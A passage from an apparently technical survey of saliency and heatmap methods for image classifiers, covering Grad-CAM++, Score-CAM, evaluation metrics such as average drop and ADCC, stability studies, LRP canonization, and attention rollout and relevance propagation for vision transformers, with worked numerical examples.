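Gradients describe only small changes, so Grad-CAM's weights can mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose the three maps in the table feed into further layers, and the husky score stops rising once the average of the snow map exceeds 1. The average in this photograph is 2, so a slight change in the snow map has no effect on the score, and the map gets a weight of zero. If the weights of maps 1 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.2, Grad-CAM gives the head 4.4, the body 1.8 and the snow nothing, although removing all the snow would lower the score. This can't happen with the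 last feature maps of ResNet-50 if Grad-CAM uses the score before its conversion to a probability, because there are only linear steps between those maps and that score.

Averaging the gradient over all cells also favours features that cover a large area. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) imagine three 80-cell feature maps that respond to an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest region almost vanishes from the heatmap. The heatmap can therefore miss the smaller of two dogs in a photograph.

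Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and multiplies each positive gradient g by its own factor before adding them up. For networks built from linear steps and ReLUs, the factor simplifies to

1 / (2 + g Σ_ij A^k_ij)

If the active cells all have the value 1, the three weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, apart from a common multiplier. The largest is now about 1.8 times the smallest, down from 7.5 times.

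### Average drop and average increase

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also introduced two scores that many later papers adopted. Both multiply the photograph by its heatmap, which fades out the unmarked areas, and run the network on the result. If the class has probability y for the full photograph and o for the faded one, the average drop is the mean over all photographs of

100 × max(0, y − o) / y

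A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop, and a smaller drop is better. The average increase is the percentage of photographs for which o is greater than y, and higher is better.

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM (36.84% against 46.56%) and a higher average increase. On the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset, it also had the lower average drop, but Grad-CAM had the higher average increase (21.43% against 18.96%). Thirteen people with no background in the field preferred the Grad-CAM++ maps by about two to one when they had a preference. Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked them which map best described the object, so the answers are evidence of plausibility, although the researchers present this as a study of trust.

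### Score-CAM

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave an example of what they call false confidence. In one photograph, the feature map with the largest of three Grad-CAM weights, 0.035, marked an animal's head. Showing the network only that region raised the class score less than showing only the region marked by either of the other two maps, which had weights of 0.027 and 0.021. They do not report how often this happens.

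Their method, which they presented at CVPR's trusted-vision workshop in 2020, uses this kind of test to set the weights:

1. Run the network on the photograph and keep the feature maps of one layer, normally the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the photograph by the rescaled map, so that only the areas it marks remain visible.
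4. Run the network on the masked photograph and subtract the class score of a blank image. The result is the rise S_k.
5. Convert the rises into weights that add up to one: α_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_m exp(S_m).
6. Add up the original feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero.

The mask from map 1 leaves the husky's head at full strength and reduces its body to a quarter. Suppose the husky score is 1 for a blank image and 3, 4 and 1.5 for the three masked photographs.

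| | Masked score | Rise | exp(rise) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (mostly head) | 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.25 |
| Map 2 (snow) | 4 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.69 |
| Map 3 (mostly body) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |

The head cell gets 0.25 × 8 + 0.06 × 2, or about 2.1. The body gets 0.7 and each snow cell gets 2.8, so the snow that Grad-CAM left out is now the brightest part of the heatmap.

The exponentials make every weight positive, so a feature map whose region lowers the class score still adds to the heatmap. The final step of removing negative values does nothing if the feature maps have none. The algorithm in the paper calculates the weights from the score before conversion to a probability, but the text can be read as recommending the probability. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so even the least useful map would then get at least 37% of the weight of the best one.

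Score-CAM runs the network once for every feature map, or 512 times for the last layer of VGG16 and 2,048 times for ResNet-50, plus once each for the original photograph and the blank image. Wang and colleagues do not report running times.

The methods were compared on VGG16, with average drop and average increase calculated over 2,000 random ImageNet photographs. The localisation test used 500 photographs in which the object filled no more than half of the image, and measured the share of the heatmap's total value that fell inside the object's box.

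| Method | Average drop (%) | Average increase (%) | Inside the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 63.5 | 5.29 | 56.1 |
| RISE | 47.0 | 14.0 | 36.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 | 48.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 | 49.3 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 | 63.7 |

Score-CAM is well ahead in every column, and its deletion and insertion scores were slightly better than those of the two gradient methods. But average drop is biased towards Score-CAM, because the test masks the photograph and runs the network, and Score-CAM chooses its weights in almost exactly the same way.

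The localisation result is weak evidence of faithfulness, partly because Wang and colleagues found in the same paper that Score-CAM could locate objects well even when the network classified badly. They show a map from a network with 22.0% accuracy, which became more focused when accuracy rose to 90.1%. If a poor classifier can produce a well-placed heatmap, readers can learn little from its placement about how the network chooses a class.

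All three class activation methods passed the randomisation test, since their heatmaps visibly changed. Wang and colleagues judged this by eye and did not measure how similar the maps were.

### A fake map with excellent scores

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a heatmap to show what average drop and average increase fail to detect. Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map barely changes it, so the class probability hardly falls. On VGG16 the average drop was 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM.

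Fake-CAM also had an average increase of 45.51%, against Score-CAM's 24.75%. Any rise in the class probability counts towards this score, however small, and a trivial change to a photograph probably raises the probability almost as often as it lowers it. In Poppi and colleagues' results, Fake-CAM beat the real methods on average drop for all six networks tested, but Score-CAM had the higher average increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Their text nonetheless states that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for all six.

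Deletion scores exposed the fake map on every network. Insertion was less reliable, since on VGG16 Fake-CAM scored 35.70 and Grad-CAM only 19.56.

As a replacement they proposed Average DCC, or ADCC, which combines three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

Coherency is the correlation between a photograph's heatmap and a new heatmap made after multiplying the photograph by the first one. Complexity is the heatmap's total value divided by that of a map that marks the whole image. ADCC combines these two measures with average drop in a harmonic mean, so one very bad component makes the whole score low. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is close to 1, so its ADCC is 0.01%.

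These are the results on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for three of the six networks, in per cent:

| | VGG16, drop | VGG16, ADCC | ResNet-50, drop | ResNet-50, ADCC | ResNeXt-101, drop | ResNeXt-101, ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 53.52 | 32.99 | 75.27 | 24.12 | 77.62 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 75.65 | 12.82 | 75.86 | 9.74 | 74.61 |
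| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 81.66 | 8.61 | 78.14 | 5.37 | 75.60 |

By average drop, Score-CAM is the best real method in all three cases and Grad-CAM the worst. By ADCC, Score-CAM is still best on VGG16 and ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM is best on ResNeXt-101, as it is on ResNeXt-50. Grad-CAM's maps mark much less of the image, which raises its ADCC score. Wang and colleagues reported measurements only for VGG16, where Grad-CAM does unusually badly.

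The results also depend heavily on the set-up. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured an average drop of 46.56%, Wang and colleagues 47.8%, and Poppi and colleagues 66.42%. The three groups used different sets of images and did not all mask them the same way. Wang and colleagues, for instance, blanked out half the pixels of every photograph.

ADCC gives Fake-CAM a low score, but a slightly more sophisticated fake could score well. A heatmap that marks the middle quarter of every photograph would have perfect coherency, because the map never changes, and a complexity of 0.25. Many ImageNet photographs have the object near the centre, so the average drop might be moderate. If it were 30%, the ADCC would be about 80%, higher than Score-CAM's on ResNet-50. Only average drop tests whether the marked region matters to the network's answer, because coherency and complexity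 describe the heatmap itself.

### Later use, and FAME

The older scores remained in use after this criticism. *VS-CAM* (2022), which adapts class activation maps to networks that treat an image as a graph of patches, calls confidence drop and increase commonly used and uses them to claim an advantage over Grad-CAM. New weightings also kept appearing, such as *FD-CAM* (2022), which combines weights from gradients with weights from changes in the class score.

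*Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) reports that these maps were in wide use by 2023. The XAI4CV call for papers at CVPR 2026 still listed activation mapping as a topic, but only one of the 29 accepted papers has "activation map" in its title. That paper, *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), disputes the step, shared by all these methods, of enlarging a coarse grid to the size of the photograph.

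Enlarging the grid makes sense only if each cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. To test this, Zhang and Günther choose one cell and change the photograph in 500 small steps, each following the gradient that pushes the cell's activations towards zero. They then map the pixels that changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended on a small area such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face.

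If this is right, the problem affects Score-CAM twice, because Score-CAM enlarges the feature maps both to mask the photograph and to draw the heatmap. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measurement of how far a cell's influence typically strays. The procedure also began as a way to fool networks, so it may show where a cell is easy to disturb rather than where its activation came from.

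To explain a class, FAME directly lowers the class score in the same way, then blurs the map of changes to produce the heatmap. Zhang and Günther tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ROAD, the removal test that needs no retraining. When ROAD removed 10% of the pixels, FAME scored 0.4253 and Grad-CAM 0.2665, where higher is better. At 50%, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 2.2562 to FAME's 2.1672. FAME's lead at 10% is unsurprising because it searches for the pixels whose alteration lowers the class score most.

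FAME is also slower than Grad-CAM, taking 2,116 seconds on 700 pairs of face images compared with 366, although Zhang and Günther found that fewer steps often gave similar pictures. They tested it only on convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work.

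## How heatmaps change with settings and definitions, 2020

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM give different heatmaps for the husky photograph because they weight the feature maps differently. Two people who run the same method on the same photograph can also get different maps if their programs draw different random masks or use different settings, such as the size of the grey square. With some methods, the map also depends on how a programmer divided the network into layers. People who agree on all of this may still mean different things when they call a region important.

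### Random draws and adjustable settings

LIME and RISE estimate importance from a random sample of masks. Suppose RISE is run twice on the four-patch network from the section on covering parts of the image, with only four masks per run. The first run happens to show the head alone (the network outputs 0.3), the head and body (0.3), the first patch of snow alone (0.6) and both patches of snow (0.6), so the head scores 0.3 and the first patch of snow 0.6. The second run shows the head with the first patch of snow (0.9), the head with the second patch (0.9), the first patch alone (0.6) and the first patch with the body (0.6), so the head scores 0.9 and the first patch 0.7. Snow appears to be the main evidence in the first map and the head in the second, although the head and the first patch of snow score the same over all possible masks. Using more masks reduces the error, but halving it takes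 four times as many.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much such choices matter. They tested seven methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, the sliding square, LIME, and Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. The test images were 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks were an ordinary GoogLeNet, an ordinary ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each.

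For each photograph they made a reference map, changed one setting and compared the new map with the reference in three ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels, and a second measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and equals 1 for identical maps. These are the average SSIM values for ResNet-50:

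| Method and setting changed | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding square, one pixel larger or smaller | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding square, 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Mask search, random seed | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Changing the random seed altered LIME's maps more than anything else in the table, even though the seed is only the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws and doesn't affect the photograph or the network. LIME looked much steadier on the edge measure, probably because the borders of its superpixels stay the same while their scores change.

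Bansal and colleagues treat all sensitivity to settings as a fault, which is fair for the random seed but less fair for the size of the square. Hiding a 5-pixel square of a husky tests whether the network needs an eye, and hiding a 53-pixel square tests whether it needs most of the face, so the two maps ought to differ. But no one knows the right size beforehand. With a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the marked area kept growing with the square until it was larger than the ball.

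They also checked whether the changes affected the maps' quality scores. For LIME on ResNet-50, the error in locating the object averaged 0.30, and for a single photograph it typically varied by 0.16 from seed to seed. The insertion score averaged 0.72 and varied by only 0.04. Averaged over all the photographs, the scores hardly changed with the seed, because a worse map of one photograph offsets a better map of another. A published average can therefore look reliable while the map of any single photograph is unreliable. Changing the number of superpixels shifted the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did, so this choice can alter a comparison between methods.

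Heatmaps of the adversarially trained networks were usually more stable, and their quality scores varied 2.4 times less on average. But when the square size varied over a wide range, heatmaps of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were less stable than those of the ordinary one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks resist changes to single pixels but not the removal of whole regions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also less accurate, classifying 56% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

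In another of their experiments, SmoothGrad's map of the ordinary ResNet-50 came to resemble the plain gradient of the adversarially trained one as SmoothGrad averaged more copies, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to 1.4. Guided backpropagation had a similar effect. Someone comparing the smoothed maps could conclude that the two networks work alike. Part of the resemblance may be just the outline of the photograph, which shows in both maps once the noise is gone, but it would still be as misleading.

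Researchers are still studying the random error. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, treat each importance score as a distribution over repeated runs and work out how far down the ranking the order remains reliable. With that, a user could at least judge whether to trust the top three regions of a LIME map or only the first.

### Necessary regions and sufficient regions

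Even without random error, calling a region "important" is ambiguous. It can mean that the network can't reach its answer without the region (necessity), or that the network reaches its answer from that region alone (sufficiency). *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020), a CVPR workshop paper, introduced separate measures for necessity and sufficiency.

The measure for necessity, N-Ord, is close to the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues:

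N-Ord = 1/(M + 1) Σ_m max(0, f(x without its top m pixels) − f(x_b))

M is the number of pixels with a positive score, m runs from 0 to M, and x_b is the baseline image. S-Ord, which measures sufficiency, is the corresponding version of the insertion score. It averages the output as the same pixels are added to the baseline image, ignoring any rise above the original level. A lower N-Ord and a higher S-Ord are better.

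The best order can differ between the two. For example, a network might output 1 for "husky" if the image shows both the ears and the muzzle, or both the tail and the snow, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of importance | Patches added until "husky" appears | S-Ord | Patches removed until it disappears | N-Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, muzzle, tail, snow | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Ears, tail, muzzle, snow | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

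The upper order is best for sufficiency because its first two patches complete a pair, while the lower order is best for necessity because its first two patches break both pairs. No order can do both, so a heatmap that is ideal by one definition must be imperfect by the other.

What *Interpreting Interpretations* adds to the older deletion and insertion scores is a reason not to expect one method to win on both.

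Both measures use only the order of the scores, not their sizes, so the paper adds a test of proportionality. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels until the removed pixels account for a given share of the total score, then separately does the same with the lowest-scoring pixels. The output should be the same both times. For the network 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with every input at 1, scores of 2, 1 and 1 pass, because removing x₁ takes away half the score and lowers the output from 4 to 2, as does removing x₂ and x₃ together. For 4x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the same scores are in the right order but fail, because removing x₁ leaves an output of 2 and removing the other two leaves 4.

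Wang, Mardziel and colleagues tested the methods on 9,600 ImageNet photographs with VGG16 and found that none was clearly best on every measure. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference image back through the network, was relatively good at necessity. Grad-CAM was relatively good at sufficiency, but its scores were not proportional. Guided backpropagation did better on sufficiency than on necessity, but the researchers declined to interpret this because the method had failed the randomisation tests.

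For a photograph of an English springer, they concluded that the dog's body was necessary for the class and its head sufficient. They compared maps from different methods, each of which scored best on one measure, so part of the contrast may come from the methods. Their stop sign example shows more clearly why the distinction matters. If a network needs to see the pole, it will miss signs that hang on a wall. This is more dangerous on a road than reporting signs where there are only poles, which happens if the pole alone is sufficient.

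Later work made both ideas more precise. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) treats them as matters of degree. For instance, it measures sufficiency as the probability of the output given the feature, and necessity as the probability of the feature given the output. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) measures how often the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to the highlighted ones. For example, the ears and muzzle might be enough for the prediction "husky", but the prediction could change to "dog sled" once the harness is visible.

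### One function, two heatmaps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can produce different heatmaps for two networks that give the same output for every possible image, because it works through the layers one at a time. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022; CVPR workshops 2023), Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues attribute these differences to certain kinds of layer, especially batch normalisation.

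The function max(0, x₂ − x₁) outputs 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. If one layer computes x₂ − x₁, the LRP rule that counts only positive weights gives all the relevance to x₂. A network can also compute the same function with a layer that computes x₁ − x₂ and a normalisation step that multiplies the result by −1. If LRP has no rule for that step and passes the relevance through unchanged, all of it goes to x₁, which now has the positive weight. Gradients are the same for both versions because they depend only on the function.

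Canonization rewrites the network so that the troublesome layers disappear and the outputs stay the same. After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean μ, divides by a fixed spread, multiplies by a learned weight g and adds a constant d. A layer that computes w·x + b, followed by this step, is therefore equivalent to a single layer with

w′ = g w / √(v + ε), b′ = g (b − μ) / √(v + ε) + d

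where v is the variance and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This works directly for VGG and ResNet. DenseNet is harder because a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next layer, so Pahde and colleagues first swap the two and give the ReLU a new threshold.

Canonization makes an LRP heatmap independent of how the network's normalisation is written, but the heatmap can still be a poor explanation. One test compared three versions of LRP on 50 ImageNet classes by blurring regions in order of relevance and measuring the average fall in the class output, where a larger fall is better. For DenseNet-121, canonization raised the score of the positive-weights rule from 0.15 to 0.31. For ResNet-18 it changed none of the three scores, and for EfficientNet-B0 it lowered one of them from 0.29 to 0.20.

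LRP also has settings, such as γ in the rule that replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. For the two-input network from the section on gradients, whose score was 3, γ = 0 gives the inputs 4.5 and −1.5, γ = 1 gives 3.6 and −0.6, and γ = 10 gives about 3.1 and −0.1. Pahde and colleagues tried six values of γ for each of four groups of layers in VGG-13, with and without canonization, for 2,592 settings in all. The best setting differed for faithfulness, localisation and complexity, so maps tuned for one test need checking with another, as with I-GOS and the deletion score.

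Someone can also deliberately alter a network so that its heatmaps mislead while it remains accurate, as Heo, Joo and Moon showed in a poster that KAIST lists for the 2019 ICCV workshop.

### Brighter, rotated and shifted photographs

If someone slightly changes the brightness, hue or saturation of the husky photograph, the dog stays where it is, so the heatmap should stay the same (invariance). If they rotate, shift or scale the photograph, the heatmap should rotate, shift or scale with it (equivariance). Tětková and Hansen (2023) tested both expectations in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*.

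They increased each change until the probability of the right class had fallen by about 10% on average. At every step they correlated the new map with the original one. For a rotated photograph, they first rotated the original map by the same angle and ignored areas that had left the frame. They then divided the average correlation by a matching average for the class probability, so a value below 1 means that the map was less stable than the prediction. These are results for ResNet-50:

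| Method | Brightness | Saturation | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.354 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.994 | 0.819 | 0.875 |
| LRP, mostly positive weights | 0.923 | 1.038 | 0.796 | 0.792 |

Training on brightened, rotated and otherwise altered photographs made almost no difference. Gradient maps had low correlations partly because they are fine-grained. When a map consists of single bright dots, moving them by a pixel can remove the correlation, even if they still cover the same part of the dog.

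Guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods, but it did badly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels it ranked highest and measured the fall in probability. They attribute this to its weak dependence on the network, which randomisation tests had also shown. Its maps mostly reproduce the photograph, so they rotate with it. LRP did well on both the stability and pixel tests, which is stronger evidence for it than stability alone.

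### How stable current methods are

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (XAI4CV 2026) that a stability test should include only pairs of images for which the network predicts the same class, because a changed prediction ought to change the explanation. Their score averages SSIM, a rescaled rank correlation, and the overlap between the 100 highest values of each heatmap. The rescaled correlation is 0.5 for two unrelated heatmaps, so their combined score is not zero.

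The suite rotates photographs by 15 degrees, shifts them by 20 pixels, brightens them, adds noise and compresses them. On ImageNet only rotation and noise left enough pairs to compare, according to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*. These are the scores for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

| Method | ResNet-50, rotation | ResNet-50, noise | ViT, rotation | ViT, noise |
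|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.726 | 0.877 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.471 | 0.642 | 0.497 | 0.768 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.470 | 0.572 | 0.490 | 0.626 |
| LIME | 0.410 | 0.470 | 0.400 | 0.570 |

GradientSHAP is related to integrated gradients but adds random sampling. Grad-CAM scores best throughout, but the rotation test favours it. The test doesn't rotate the original map before comparing it with the new one, so a map that follows the dog perfectly still loses points. Rotating the image by 15 degrees moves a spot 60 pixels from the centre by about 16 pixels. That is half the width of a Grad-CAM cell on ResNet-50, but it is enough that the fine dots in integrated gradients maps no longer overlap at all.

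The figures for excluded pairs are also hard to believe. Fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet photographs supposedly kept their class after a 20-pixel shift, while about 70% kept it after heavy noise. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report at least 553 pairs in every condition, but 0.1% of their 40,000 ImageNet photographs is 40. Until someone explains these numbers, the noise results are the most reliable part of the study.

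In the noise results, integrated gradients gives the transformer the most stable maps of the four networks tested, and Grad-CAM gives it the least stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a similar reversal for three chest X-ray networks that all classified almost perfectly. It argues that no one should call a network's explanations stable based on only one heatmap method.

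Developers still use stability to promote new methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that, on six networks, the middle half of its method's stability scores never overlapped with that of any competing method. But Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar warn that a perfectly stable method may consistently mark irrelevant features. A faithful map may also have to change when the prediction doesn't. If brightening the husky photograph washes out the texture of the snow, the network may rely on the dog's head instead and still predict "husky". Because the class is the same, the suite would keep this pair of images and give a lower score to a heatmap that moved from the snow to the head.

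## Explaining vision transformers, 2021 to 2023

A vision transformer seems to avoid the problem of how to weight feature maps. For the husky photograph, the class token in the last layer has an attention weight for each of the 196 patches, which form a 14-by-14 grid. Averaging the weights over the 12 heads and enlarging the grid produces a heatmap.

### What attention weights leave out

An attention layer sums α_ij v_j over the tokens, so one token's contribution to another depends on its value vector v_j as well as the attention weight α_ij. Suppose the class token gives a patch of snow a weight of 0.6 and the dog's head a weight of 0.2. If each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the husky score for the snow and 5 for the head, the snow contributes 0.06 and the head contributes 1. The attention map is brightest on the snow, although the head contributes about 17 times as much. A patch that lowers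 the husky score can also be bright, because attention weights are never negative.

The map also omits residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing representation. If the class token already contains enough evidence for "husky" after layer 9, its attention in layer 12 may hardly affect the answer. Averaging the heads adds another error, because it gives a head whose output later layers don't use the same weight as one that determines the class.

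Tokens mix as they pass through the layers, which can make attention weights a poor guide to the importance of each input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested this in a six-layer text transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the class token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, the layer people usually plot.

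### The dispute over attention

Language model researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradients, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. The same can happen in a vision transformer. If two patches of snow have identical value vectors, moving all the attention from one to the other changes the heatmap but not the output.

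Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to produce its weights by a learned rule. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. In the snow example, both heatmaps would correctly show where the network got its evidence.

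Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Attention weights are an exact record of one step in the computation, so they can show where a layer took information from, but not how the output would change if a patch were removed, which is what most people take a heatmap to show. Abnar and Zuidema took a middle position, arguing that attention should not be equated with explanation but can still offer meaningful interpretations. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still describes the question as open.

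### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout corrects for two of the omissions, the residual connections and the mixing across layers. For each layer it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix W, then mixes in the identity matrix I to represent what each token keeps:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

It then multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. The row for the class token in the product is the heatmap.

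Take a network with two layers and three tokens: class, dog and snow. In the first layer, every token gives a weight of 0.2 to the class token, 0.2 to the dog and 0.6 to the snow. In the second, the class token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to the dog and 0.2 to the snow. After mixing in the identity matrix, the rows are:

| | From class | From dog | From snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
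| Layer 1, dog token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, snow token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rollout, class token | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The rollout score for snow is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. Rollout ranks the snow above the dog, even though the dog has three times the snow's weight in the last layer, because the dog and class tokens already contained information from the snow by then.

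In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the placeholder test from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the scores with gradients on a sentiment classifier, where the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw weights. They also tried attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input. They found it more reliable than rollout, but it is far slower.

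Rollout still leaves out the value vectors. The snow would score 0.35 even if its value vector were zero in both layers. The equal split between old and new content is also an assumption, and the map is the same for every class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the network's hidden states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers rollout because it stays close to the attention matrices that route information to the class token. That is a good reason to use rollout to study routing, but not to explain why the network chose "husky" over "wolf".

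### Relevance for a chosen class

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), from the main CVPR conference of 2021, keeps the multiplication across layers but replaces the attention weights. The method starts with the score of one class and passes relevance back through the whole network, as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does. Two operations in a transformer make this propagation difficult.

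Two operations in transformers cause problems for the usual rule for propagating relevance. The first is multiplying two computed quantities, such as attention weights and values. For 2 × 3 = 6, the rule gives the output's full relevance to both factors, so the total doubles. The second is the residual connection, which adds two quantities that may have opposite signs. If 101 and −100 add up to 1, and the sum has a relevance of 1, the rule assigns them relevances of 101 and −100. The total is still correct, but the individual relevances can grow very large over many layers.

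Chefer and colleagues rescale the two sides so that each gets a share of the total proportional to its absolute size. Each factor in the multiplication gets half, and the two sides of the addition get 101/201 and 100/201, about 0.5 each. This keeps the numbers stable, but a branch that counted against the class now has positive relevance.

For each attention matrix A, they then combine the relevance R with the gradient ∇A of the class score:

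Ā = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ R)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The heatmap is the class token's row in the product of these matrices over all layers. Unlike rollout, the method uses gradients, which reflect both the value vectors and the class. The gradient of the husky score with respect to α_ij depends on v_j, so a token with a zero value vector gets nothing from that layer, and the gradient is different for "husky" and "wolf". However, the method discards evidence against the class instead of subtracting it. A patch with products of 0.4 in one head and −0.4 in another averages 0.2 over the two heads, not zero.

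Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the base version of the vision transformer. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images.

| Method | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Overlap with outlines |
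|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 40.82 |
| LRP, positive weights | 43.49 | 41.94 | 32.89 |
| LRP, last attention layer only | 50.49 | 19.64 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 54.16 | 17.03 | 61.95 |

Their method is best in every column, but it leads rollout by only about one point in the first, which is hardly the "large margin" they claim. Its widest lead over rollout is in the overlap with outlines, which measures plausibility. The method still scored 52.43, 18.01 and 59.93 when it used only the last attention layer, without multiplying across layers, so most of the gain comes from combining relevance with gradients.

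The evidence that the maps depend on the class comes mainly from photographs containing two kinds of object, in which the method highlighted whichever one the researchers asked about. A follow-up by the same group, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), extended the approach to transformers that process images and text together.

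### Vision DiffMask

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which CVF lists for XAI4CV 2023, trains small networks called gates to learn which patches a transformer can do without, rather than tracing relevance backwards. The transformer itself stays fixed while the gates are trained.

There are 14 gates. Two read the patches before the first layer, with and without their position codes, and the other 12 read the tokens after each layer. For every patch, each gate produces a number between 0 and 1. During training the program draws these numbers at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0, so that the gates learn to hide patches completely. The product of the 14 numbers is the patch's mask value z_i, which means that a single gate can hide a patch. The transformer then runs again on

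x̂_i = z_i x_i + (1 − z_i) b

where x_i is the patch and b is a replacement that the program learns along with the gates and uses for every image. Nalmpantis and colleagues avoided black patches because a transformer treats black as information too.

Training minimises the number of visible patches, on condition that the class probabilities stay close to the original ones:

minimise Σ (number of patches with z_i > 0), subject to D_KL(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ 0.1

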